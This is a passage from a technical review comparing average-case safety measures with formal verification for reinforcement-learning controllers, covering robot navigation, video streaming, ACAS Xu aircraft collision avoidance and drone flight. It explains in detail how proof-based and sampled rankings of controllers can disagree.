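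As the policies learned, the safe rate began to follow the success rate. Then, around epoch 25,000, the navigation policies' safe rate dropped while their success rate stayed high. The researchers noticed that the robot was now trying to shorten its path by driving closer to obstacles. The robot arm showed a similar late drop, but the pole-balancing task did not. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have had no reason to prefer the earlier navigation policies.

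Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern for navigation and the robot arm when they repeated the experiment with ProVe, which suggests that the sampled bounds did not cause the drop. The safe rate started high, rose and fell with the success rate for a while, became unstable, and was lower overall by the end. They again attributed this to shorter and riskier paths. This explanation comes from watching the robots, and neither study tested it, for example by removing the reward for short paths.

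The ProVe paper calls the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure, and supports this with 10,000 runs of the pole-balancing task, in which the policy rarely entered the states where it broke a rule. But the 2020 paper correctly says that the rate may be above or below the true probability, because some states in the region are more likely than others. Controller A in the earlier example has a violation rate of 2% but errs in 4% of visits, because its faults lie where runs spend most of their time.

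### Equal rewards and different proofs in video streaming

More recently, in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) checked saved versions of Pensieve, a controller that picks one of six quality levels for each few seconds of streamed video. One of the properties they checked is that Pensieve must not drop the quality by three levels or more when the measured network speed rises slightly and nothing else changes.

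This property compares two decisions, so the verifier receives two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the slightly changed input. Six pairs of quality levels count as too large a drop. For each pair, the verifier searches for an input on which the first copy picks the higher level and the second copy picks the lower one. If it proves that no such input exists for any pair, the property holds.

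The researchers trained two networks, one with 103,174 parameters and one with 27,142. The networks earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but their verification results differed substantially, and the smaller network left about 45% fewer queries undecided. As the larger network trained, the verifiers proved a larger share of its queries safe, but a few violations remained in the last versions, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training.

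The early Pensieve versions broke the property more often, whereas the early robots in the 2020 study had high safe rates. These findings are compatible because a Pensieve query either passes or fails, while a safe rate can stay high despite many bad inputs. The properties also differ, since the Pensieve property concerns how a decision changes between two similar inputs. Zangooei and colleagues still give the same warning about trivial safety. A controller that always picked the same quality level would satisfy all their properties but be useless, so they recommend the checks only for controllers that already earn a good reward.

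The results also depend on the size of the input region, which shrinks much faster than the percentages in the study might suggest. The researchers varied how much of each input's range they checked, from 60% to 100%, and the verifiers decided most queries at 60% and 80%. Pensieve has 25 inputs, six of which indicate the available quality levels. If those six are fixed, checking 80% of the range of each of the other 19 covers only about 1.4% of the full region's volume. For Aurora, the congestion controller with continuous actions, three verifiers proved all three properties at 70% of each range, which is about 4% of the volume for its nine inputs. At 100%, one of the verifiers found a violation of every property and the other two ran out of time.

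Some of the violations are large. In a third system, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. The network was almost idle at the time. The researchers think such situations were rare in the training data and that ordinary performance measures would probably not reveal the fault.

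### Four ways to train the same robot

In these studies, the average-case measure was reward or success. Marchesini and colleagues also measured collisions, so we can compare two measures meant to capture safety. Their robot has 11 lidar readings and two inputs for the target's position. It trained in arenas 4 m across, some with fixed obstacles and some with moving ones.

In the arenas used for the comparison, the robot's lidar could detect the obstacles but the robot could drive straight through them. Each collision added to the cost without ending the run. Driving through an obstacle could therefore be the fastest way to the target, and a policy had to give up some reward to avoid it. The group compared four methods:

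- Plain PPO maximises the reward and takes no account of collisions.
- Cost-penalised PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the robot collides.
- Violation-penalised PPO subtracts a sampled violation rate when the robot is in a state that one of the rules covers.
- LPPO, or Lagrangian PPO, adjusts the weight of the collision penalty during training to keep the average cost below a limit. The group set this limit to the average cost of cost-penalised PPO.

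A collision cost is positive where the robot hits something and zero a few centimetres away, so the policy has to collide many times to learn which situations are dangerous. The violation penalty is meant to fix this by using the sampled violation rate, which shows how the policy would act across the whole dangerous region without the robot having to enter it.

After training, the group ran the best policy from each seed in a new arena, 6 m across, with fixed and moving obstacles. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

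| Method | Targets reached | Cost | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 |
| Cost-penalised PPO | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 |
| Violation-penalised PPO | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 |
| LPPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 |

Cost and violation score rank the controllers in the same order, though the gap between violation-penalised PPO and LPPO is too small to mean much. During training, the software computed the violation only when the robot entered a state covered by a rule. If the group calculated the score in the test arena the same way, both measures depend on which states the robot visited, which may partly explain why they agree.

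### One rule in the opposite order

The ProVe results are a better test because they depend only on the network, not on where the robot drove. The group averaged them over the final policies from every seed. The violation rates below are fractions, not percentages.

| Obstacles in training | Rule | Plain PPO | Cost-penalised | Violation-penalised | LPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Forward | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
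| Fixed | Left | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Fixed | Right | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Fixed | Sum | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Moving | Forward | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Moving | Left | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Moving | Right | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Moving | Sum | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The paper gives LPPO's sum for fixed obstacles as 1.21, but the three entries add up to 1.17. If the entries are right, the order by total violation is the same for fixed and moving obstacles and matches the order by cost in the test arena: violation-penalised PPO, LPPO, cost-penalised PPO, plain PPO. If the sum is right instead, LPPO ties with cost-penalised PPO for fixed obstacles.

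Safety cost and total violation agree more closely on the order of the controllers than on the size of the differences between them. Cost-penalised PPO had about half the safety cost of plain PPO in the test arena. Its total violation was 56% lower with moving obstacles but only 2% lower with fixed ones.

The order of these two methods reverses on the forward rule. Cost-penalised PPO broke the rule on a larger share of the region than plain PPO, 0.27 against 0.25 with fixed obstacles and 0.32 against 0.24 with moving ones. An evaluator who looked only at this rule because they cared most about head-on collisions would choose plain PPO, which had twice the safety cost in the test arena.

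The evidence for this reversal is weak. With fixed obstacles, the standard deviations are 0.07 for plain PPO and 0.15 for cost-penalised PPO, so with ten seeds each, a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. With moving obstacles, cost-penalised PPO has a standard deviation of 0.23, and the difference of 0.08 is only slightly larger than its standard error. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for plain PPO on all three rules in this setting. If correct, this would mean that ten separately trained networks had almost identical violation rates, which seems unlikely. The evidence for the difference in cost is much stronger, because that difference is about nine times its standard error.

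The two tables also describe different sets of policies. The ProVe results are averages over the final policies from all seeds, calculated separately for each kind of training arena, while the test-arena results use only the best policy from each seed. A policy with a high violation rate on the forward rule may therefore be missing from the test-arena results. Confirming the reversal would require measuring cost and violation rate on the same individual networks.

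If the reversal is real, the way the policies learn may explain it. A robot penalized for collisions learns to turn away early, so it seldom gets close to an obstacle. The forward rule applies only when the front lidar reading is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network would then get little practice in these states, and it could choose badly there without adding much to the safety cost. Nobody has tested this explanation on these policies.

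The shape of the region also weakens the link between the two measures. The forward rule restricts one lidar reading and lets each of the other ten take any value. At most points in this region, the distance therefore jumps at random from one beam to the next. Walls and boxes rarely produce such readings, so a policy's choices at these points count towards its violation rate but may have almost no effect on how often it collides.

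### Low cost from a robot that rarely arrives

LPPO looks like one of the two safest methods by either measure, but it reached only 2.5 targets on average, compared with 10.0 for plain PPO. With moving obstacles, the group found that LPPO did not learn to navigate effectively. A robot that seldom completes its task can avoid many situations where it might collide, just as the untrained agents of 2020 satisfied most of their rules by staying still.

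Dividing the mean cost by the mean number of targets reached gives a different order. Violation-penalised PPO has a cost of 2.3 per target, cost-penalised PPO 4.0, plain PPO 5.2 and LPPO 7.3. By this measure, LPPO is worse than plain PPO, which ignores collisions. The ratio is crude, because a robot can incur cost in runs where it reaches no targets, but it suits an operator who needs a fixed number of deliveries. LPPO's mean cost of 18.2 also shows that its robots were moving. They collided about as much as the violation-penalised robots and reached a third as many targets.

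These three rules only forbid actions, so neither a cost nor a violation rate based on them reveals the problem. Evaluators can report task success next to the safety score or add a property that requires progress, as Amir and colleagues did with their loop checks. The ProVe paper included such a rule, which required its navigation robot to drive straight on when the target was ahead and the lidar detected no obstacles.

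Violation-penalised PPO did better than LPPO and cost-penalised PPO on both safety and success. Its violation rate was low partly because, unlike the other methods, it was trained with a penalty based on the same three rules that ProVe later checked. Its low safety cost in the new arena is more convincing, because the penalty did not count collisions directly.

### Collisions that no rule covers

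The three rules did not cover every collision. Marchesini and colleagues trained with these rules alone and counted how many applied each time the robot entered an unsafe state. The average was below one, so in some unsafe states none of the rules applied. A policy could have a violation rate of zero on all three and still collide in such a state.

To fill the gaps, the software created a new rule whenever the robot entered an unsafe state. The rule covered a fixed-size box around that state and forbade the action the robot had just taken. Each automatic rule therefore forbids only one action, even where several would be dangerous. The group also used this method alone on a simulated drone, for which they found rules hard to write by hand. They report that violation-penalised PPO again had the best balance of reward and cost. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property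 Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Mapless Navigation*, also collect rules during training because writing them by hand requires detailed knowledge of the task.

The two measures agree more closely when the rules come from training runs, because the regions lie around states the robot has visited. But the violation rate then depends on the training history as well as the policy. If two policies' training runs produced different rules, the evaluator must check both policies against the same set to compare them fairly.

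*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2026), a later journal article, keeps the violation penalty and the automatic rules but adds probabilistic guarantees to the sampled estimate. The 2023 study could show only that its estimates were close to ProVe's for ten policies. Such a guarantee limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the true rate, even for a policy that no verifier has checked. For a sense of scale, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, puts an estimate from 100 independent samples within 14 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, and one from 10,000 samples within 1.4 points. The article reports that the violation penalty reduced the number of unsafe states the agents entered and improved performance over existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in robot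 navigation. The guarantee makes the estimate a more reliable basis for ranking policies whose violation rates are far apart, though it is still not a proof.

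## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks in simulation and under proof

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, tracks nearby aircraft and advises the drone when and which way to turn. Its designers stored these decisions in a large table, and researchers later trained neural networks to replace it, so the two can be compared as controllers for the same job. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, simulated both and found slightly fewer near collisions with the networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then found encounters in which networks of this kind steer the drone into a collision that it would have avoided by flying straight. They did not analyze the table in the same way, so the two results suggest a rank reversal but do not establish one.

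### Replacing a two-gigabyte table with 45 networks

The system bases its advice on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It can advise one of four turns, either weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second), to the left or right. The fifth option, "clear of conflict", means no turn is advised.

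To build the table, the designers divided the seven quantities into a grid of states and scored all five options in each state. They used dynamic programming, which computes an option's score from the scores of the states that can follow it. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and takes the option with the best score.

The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Using fewer grid points where scores change smoothly reduced it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million states still needed more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted a version under 120 MB that could run on older aircraft computers, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

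Their first network needed only 2.4 MB. They trained it to reproduce the table's scores, with an extra penalty for errors that could change which option ranked first. It still chose a different option from the table in 2.02% of the grid states, and it took 50 times as long to run. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one network has to run for each state, so the array is slightly faster than the table.

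### Ten million simulated encounters

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The 2018 study estimated how often this happens by simulating three-dimensional encounters with varied geometries and sensor noise. It gives little detail about the sampling, but Bak and Tran report that the researchers drew the encounters from probability distributions of actual manoeuvres.

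In the first test of 1.5 million encounters, the single large network had 127 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, and the table had 155. The network gave an alert in 53.1% of encounters, compared with 55.5% for the table. The researchers then updated the table because clear-of-conflict advisories interrupted its alerts too often. They compared the new table with the 45 small networks in 10 million encounters.

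| System | Near mid-air collisions per million | Encounters with an alert | Alert reverses direction | Alert stops and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 45 networks, one penalty removed from training | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| 45 networks, final version | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

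The first version had 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table, even though it disturbed the flight less often. Part of the cause was the table's penalty for ending an alert while the two aircraft are still due to pass within 4,000 feet. The penalty begins abruptly at that distance, and networks approximate abrupt changes poorly. Julian and colleagues removed it from the training data and added it back to the networks' scores afterwards. They also trained the final version to allow for other adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight.

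The final networks had 1.4% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table. If every encounter carries equal weight, that is about 1,451 for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference of 21. Counts of this size from two independent samples would typically differ by about 50 by chance. Both systems flew the same encounters, which makes the comparison more precise than one between independent samples, but the study reports no margin of error. The most cautious reading is that the networks and the table are about equally safe on average.

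### What a single-decision property covers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver of that name and used it to check ten properties of the 45 networks. The third property describes an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone:

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4° of exactly opposite;
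- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

"Clear of conflict" must not get the best score anywhere in this region. Katz and colleagues specified this property for 42 of the networks and proved it for all of them.

The researchers made 171 checks across the ten properties. The solver proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time on five. The second property, which forbids ranking "clear of conflict" worst when a much slower intruder is far away, accounts for 35 of the counterexamples. The researchers decided these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The remaining counterexample was an input on which one network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. At most nine of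 the 45 networks satisfied every property checked on them.

A network can satisfy the third property and still be dangerous. In the region it covers, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. Even a strong turn moves the drone less than 30 feet sideways in that time, so two aircraft at the same altitude will pass within about 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property also accepts a turn in either direction, including the wrong one. Avoiding the near collision requires good advice many seconds earlier, in states the property does not cover.

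Julian and Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, call these properties "only sanity checks". They are still widely used. The 2026 verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included the original ten properties in 186 checks, each limited to 116 seconds.

### Working backwards from a collision

Ruling out a collision requires a closed-loop check. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, ran one from small sets of starting states in chosen scenarios. Bak and Tran attempted one for every starting direction, heading and speed within the system's operating range. They made assumptions that favour the networks:

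- the intruder flies straight at constant speed;
- the drone also keeps a constant speed and receives new advice once a second;
- it follows the advice immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate;
- the sensors make no errors.

A real system has to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these. If it fails here, the cause cannot be a bad sensor reading, a slow response or an unexpected manoeuvre by the intruder.

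The method has two parts. The first, state quantisation, rounds the state before the network receives it. Bak and Tran began with position squares 500 feet wide, speed bands of 100 feet per second and heading slices of 1.5°. A network gives the same advice throughout each cell, so one run shows what it does anywhere in that cell. The idea comes from *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021), which applied it to single decisions. It works for networks of any size, provided they have few inputs.

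The second part, backward reachability, starts from the collisions and asks how the aircraft could have got there:

1. Bak and Tran cover all the unsafe states with small pieces. They place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and the drone anywhere within 500 feet. Four position squares, 11 speed bands for the drone, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, five possible last advisories and two vertical cases (level with the intruder, or losing vertical separation over time) give 1,267,200 pieces.
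2. For each piece, the program reverses the last second of flight. While the drone holds one turn rate, its motion over a second is linear and reversible, so the program can compute the set of earlier states exactly.
3. The program runs the networks on every cell that this earlier set touches. It keeps the cells where a network would have given the advice assumed in step 2 and discards the rest, because from those the drone would have flown differently.
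4. If a remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) from the intruder, outside the system's range, there is a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision. Otherwise the program goes back another second from the cells that remain.

If the program runs out of earlier states for every piece, the quantised system is safe. For example, a vehicle on a line starts at position 5, crashes at 0, and moves one position at each step. Its controller advances towards 0 from 5, 4, 2 and 1 but retreats from 3. Working back from the crash, the vehicle could have come from 1, and before that from 2. It could have reached 2 only by advancing from 3, where the controller retreats, or by retreating from 1, where the controller advances. The search ends there, so no path leads from the start to the crash. A check of single decisions would have classed the controller as unsafe because of its choices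 at 1 and 2, which the vehicle never reaches.

Forward reachability usually over-approximates and can raise false alarms. The backward search is exact for the quantised system, which rounds the networks' inputs. The original networks do not round their inputs, so when the program finds a path to a collision, it replays the starting state on them. If the aircraft miss each other, the program halves the cell sizes and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this eventually produces either a safety proof for the quantised system or a collision in the original one. The safety proof does not extend to the original networks. The program also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one that occurs between checks.

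### A turn into the path of a faster aircraft

With the initial cell sizes, the program usually found a collision in the original networks in less than a minute. In the most worrying case, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The intruder is 61,462 feet away, behind the drone and to its left, and flies at 1,100 feet per second on a course 17° to the right of the drone's. The drone flies at 114 feet per second.

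If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross well behind the drone and then overtake it on the right, about 4,260 feet away at the closest point. For seven seconds the networks advise no turn. Then, with the intruder still 54,540 feet away, they advise a weak right turn, and they keep advising right turns for the next 54 seconds. In that time the drone turns through 88.5° and moves about 3,700 feet to the right, into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

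None of the ten properties applies at any point in this encounter, so proving all ten for every network would not have ruled out this collision. Several require a much faster drone. Others require an intruder flying in nearly the opposite direction to the drone, or apply only to networks that are not used when the two aircraft are at equal altitude.

The other collisions suggest different faults. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but at 140 feet per second the drone is too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. Another collision happens after 159 seconds, with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the intruder's measured direction jumps from −180° to 180°. The command changes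 from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at that moment, so the jump in the input is the likely cause.

### Where closed-loop proofs succeed

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. Using smaller cells, they proved the quantised system safe in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million pieces. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision with the original networks when the drone flew at 964. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit.

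Speed also helps explain an earlier study's more favourable result. Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on ACAS Xu, allowing for variation in how both aircraft turn. But they fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. At those speeds, Bak and Tran also proved the quantised version of the larger networks safe, in about a minute.

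*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) seeks proofs that hold for unlimited time rather than a fixed number of steps. It maps counterexample regions for networks that give vertical advice. It also describes an airship controller that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still examines single decisions by the ACAS Xu networks, bounding the probability that a network breaks the second property. Its version of that property forbids ranking "clear of conflict" best, whereas the version used by Katz and colleagues forbids ranking it worst.

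### How rare the collisions are

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same favourable assumptions, drawing directions, headings and speeds uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two vertical cases. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The average was 0.07 when the aircraft were losing vertical separation over time, or about one in 21 million.

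The random runs missed the more extreme collisions. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, no collision involved a drone faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one with a drone flying at 882. The slowest intruder in a random collision flew at 928 feet per second, while the slowest in a collision found by the search flew at 390.

Even on this measure the networks do well. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass within 500 feet of each other in about 0.26% of encounters, or 3,850 per batch, a figure that follows from geometry because the intruder's direction is random. A simulation that checks once a second would miss some of these passes, but the networks still seem to prevent more than 99% of them. A drone with no avoidance system would also fail the closed-loop proof, so a pass-or-fail verdict ranks it the same as a drone that follows the networks.

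These frequencies do not measure how often the collisions would occur in real airspace. Uniform sampling gives a drone at 114 feet per second and an intruder near the speed of sound the same weight as any other pair of speeds. The encounter model used in the 2018 study probably gives such a pair very little weight, but nobody has reported the figure. The 11 collisions per million in the uniform runs also cannot be compared with the 145 in the 2018 study, which had noisy sensors and a different mix of encounters.

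### Only the networks faced the proof

A rank reversal would require the networks to be safer than the table on average but less safe under formal verification. The evidence that they are safer on average is weak, because the difference in near mid-air collisions is so small. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so there is no verification result for the table to compare with theirs. The table may well have similar faults, since the networks learned from it. It may also have faults of its own, because Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which the networks avoid a near mid-air collision and the table does not.

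The studies also may not have tested the same networks. The small networks in the 2018 study had 45 neurons per layer, while those that Katz and colleagues and Bak and Tran checked had 50. The 2018 system also adds the penalty for ending an alert too early, along with its other adjustments, before it chooses an option. Bak and Tran take the advice straight from the networks and describe no such step. The full system might therefore avoid some of the collisions they found, or have others.

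A smaller discrepancy concerns the times until loss of vertical separation for which the networks were trained. Katz and colleagues give the sixth time as 40 seconds, and Bak and Tran give it as 50. If 40 is right, Bak and Tran sometimes ran the wrong network when the aircraft were losing vertical separation. This would not affect the turn into the intruder's path, because only the networks for zero seconds are used at equal altitude.

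The backward search could also determine whether the table is safe, because it requires only the advice a controller gives in each cell. If the table is safe, the reversal in ranking would be real. If it also fails, an evaluator could compare the share of starting states from which each controller collides. Researchers may not be able to get the table, since Julian and Kochenderfer noted in 2019 that parts of the ACAS X family were not public. But their open-source HorizontalCAS includes both a table and networks trained from it, so researchers could run the simulations and the proof on the same pair of controllers.

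## How far ahead driving and drone controllers can be proved safe

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from the starting states, whereas Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. Wu and colleagues used the forward method to check controllers for simulated cars and drones, and also ran the controllers from millions of random starting states. On their hardest task, the verifier proved the MBPPO controller safe for 15 steps from 41.1% of the starting region but could not prove the PPO-PID controller safe from any of it. PPO-PID nevertheless stayed safe in more of the sampled runs than MBPPO did.

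### Pushing a box of states forward

A forward verifier often stores the possible states as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. At each step, it bounds the actions the controller could take from states in the box, then the states those actions could lead to, and draws a new box around those states. The proof holds until a box contains an unsafe state.

The toy vehicle near the start showed how bounds loosen when a verifier treats the deviation and the correction as independent. They also loosen because a box is often the wrong shape for the set of states the system can reach. Suppose the state is a point (x, y) that rotates by 45° around the origin at every step, and that it starts anywhere in the square where x and y are between −1 and 1. After one step, the square has become a diamond with its corners 1.41 from the origin. The verifier encloses the diamond in an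 upright square, which also extends to 1.41 in x and y but includes four corner regions that the state can't reach. At the next step it rotates this larger square, so the bound grows by another factor of 1.41. After eight steps the bound is 16, although the state never gets further than 1.41 from the origin. If states with x above 3 are unsafe, the proof fails at the fourth step.

The verifier can avoid this by bounding two steps at once. Two 45° turns make a quarter turn, which maps the starting square onto itself, so the bound after every second step is 1. The verifier can also split the starting square into 100 small ones. Each small box still grows 16-fold in eight steps, but only from a half-width of 0.1 to 1.6, and together the boxes reach 2.5 instead of 16. Splitting extends the proof from three steps to eight.

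Wu and colleagues use both remedies, and both are computationally demanding. Bounding the whole horizon at once would need too much memory, so they divide it into segments, bound each segment as a whole, and pass only the final box to the next. For 20 steps of lane following, this reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 185.5 seconds to 24.8. Splitting the starting region becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. Their three-dimensional drone has 12, and splitting its whole starting region to the finest width they allow would produce about 10¹⁶ boxes, so they split mainly along the quantities that matter most for safety, such as position and angle.

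In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) measured how much these choices matter. Their tool, DiffReach, describes each set by linear expressions plus an error interval. They compared it with immrax, which propagates plain intervals, over ten steps of a drone's equations of motion. The immrax bounds overflowed to infinity for up to 95% of the starting sets. In another test, splitting the starting set into eight reduced the volume of DiffReach's bounds from 91.9 to 27.6.

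Even DiffReach, the better tool, gives loose bounds over long horizons. Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a drone with a neural controller and compared DiffReach's sets with sampled ones. The median DiffReach set had 18.6 times the volume of the sampled set without splitting and 6.2 times with it. These ratios exclude the cases in which the bounds became infinite, 42% of the total without splitting and 24% with it. A sampled set is always somewhat smaller than the true set, so part of the gap may come from the sampling rather than from DiffReach.

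### Five tasks and six training methods

Wu and colleagues used five tasks. In lane following, a car has to hold its speed and stay near the centre of the lane. In vehicle avoidance, it drives to a target past five moving obstacles. In two other tasks, a drone flies in a vertical plane, with fixed obstacles in one and moving obstacles in the other. In the last task, a drone flies in three dimensions past fixed obstacles. The drones' controllers act every 0.02 seconds, so 15 steps last 0.3 seconds, 50 steps last one second, and a full run of 500 steps lasts ten seconds.

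Five of the training methods aim for a high reward and a low average cost:

- PPO-Lag adjusts the weight of the safety penalty during training, like LPPO in the Turtlebot study.
- PPO-PID adjusts the weight with a feedback rule from control engineering.
- CAP and MBPPO learn a model of how the system moves and use it in training.
- RESPO repeatedly estimates which states lead to a violation.

Wu and colleagues' own method, VSRL (verified safe reinforcement learning), adds the verifier's bounds to the quantity that training minimises. Suppose the car must stay out of the stretch from x = 2 to x = 3. If the verifier's bounds on x run from a lower value l to an upper value u, the added cost is

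max(u − 2, 0) × max(3 − l, 0)

With bounds from 0.5 to 2.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Training applies this penalty even if the car's true range is 0.6 to 1.8 and it never enters the stretch. The controller can reduce the penalty by keeping the car further away, or by responding in a way that is easier to bound, so that the upper bound falls from 2.2 to 1.9 while the car behaves almost as before.

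VSRL trains the controller to stay safe for one step, then for two, and so on up to the target number of steps. It stores starting regions whose bounds came close to an unsafe state at earlier steps, so that later training doesn't undo the earlier proofs. If parts of the starting region remain unproved at the end, VSRL groups them by the kind of violation and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. When a run begins, the system looks up which copy has a safety proof for that starting state.

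### Zero per cent proved, 89.4% safe in sampling

The table gives the results for the three-dimensional drone. The verified horizon is in steps, and the other figures are percentages of the starting region.

| Method | Verified horizon | Proved safe for 15 steps | Safe in sampling, 15 steps | Safe in sampling, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 3 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
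| CAP | 4 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 59.2 |
| MBPPO | 1 | 41.1 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| RESPO | 1 | 0.0 | 65.7 | 21.3 |
| VSRL | 15 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Among the five baselines, MBPPO ranks first by the share of the starting region proved safe for 15 steps, but third by the share found safe in sampling over the same 15 steps. The clearest reversal is between MBPPO and PPO-PID. PPO-PID was not proved safe from any measurable part of the region, but in sampling it was safe from 14 percentage points more of the region than MBPPO was.

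The two figures for each controller are lower and upper bounds on the share of the region from which it is safe. Within the modelled dynamics, every proved state is safe, and every state from which a sampled run failed is unsafe. That share is between 41.1% and about 75.4% for MBPPO, and between 0% and about 89.4% for PPO-PID. These ranges overlap, so the proofs don't establish which controller is safer.

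The sampled figures can probably show which controller is safer. The modelled system is deterministic, so a single run shows whether its starting state is safe for 15 steps. With ten million evenly drawn starting states, the sampling error in a percentage would typically be less than 0.02 points. If the runs used the same model as the proofs, the true shares of safe starting states are close to the upper ends of the intervals, and PPO-PID is safer than MBPPO over 15 steps. The verifier's bounds were too loose to prove this. PPO-PID was safe but unproved from about 89% of the region, compared with about 34% for MBPPO.

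An operator who can choose where the drone starts could still use the proof for MBPPO. By starting the drone only in the 41.1% of the region that the proof covers, the operator would know that the modelled drone is safe for 0.3 seconds. For PPO-PID, the operator would know that about one starting state in ten leads to a failure in that time, but would have no proof that any particular state is safe.

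### Failures after the proof ends

In the two-dimensional task with fixed obstacles, the proved and sampled rankings disagree instead because they cover different numbers of steps. The verifier proved MBPPO safe for 50 steps from 58.9% of the starting region and CAP from 0.0%. Sampling over 50 steps gives the same order, with MBPPO safe from 99.9% of the region and CAP from 99.5%. Over the full 500 steps, the order reverses because MBPPO falls to 84.5% while CAP stays at 99.5%.

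Tighter bounds would not remove this reversal. Even a perfect verifier would rank MBPPO ahead at 50 steps, because MBPPO fails slightly less often in the first second, though it fails much more often in the next nine. The drone may not reach the difficult obstacles in its first second, but Wu and colleagues don't report where the failures happen.

The 50-step scores did not predict this drop. At 50 steps, RESPO scored almost the same as MBPPO, with 60.4% proved and 99.9% safe in sampling, but at 500 steps it was still safe when started from 99.9% of the region. An evaluator who compares a short proof with the success rate of full runs is therefore comparing different lengths of time as well as different kinds of evidence.

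### One difficult corner

Two scores from the same verifier can also rank controllers differently. For the three-dimensional drone, CAP has the longest verified horizon of the five baselines, at four steps, but the verifier proved it safe for 15 steps from 0.0% of the region. MBPPO has a verified horizon of only one step, but it has the highest share of the region proved safe for 15 steps.

The drone's lowest starting positions are only 0.05 units above the ground, and the paper's appendix places the face of one obstacle exactly at the edge of the starting region. The actual setup probably left a small gap, because a drone starting on that edge could drift into the obstacle at the first step whatever its controller did, and every controller has a horizon of at least one step. A slightly loose bound near the ground or the obstacle is enough to end the horizon for the whole region. MBPPO's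 bounds must fail early somewhere but stay tight over much of the rest of the region. CAP's bounds hold everywhere for four steps and have failed almost everywhere by step 15.

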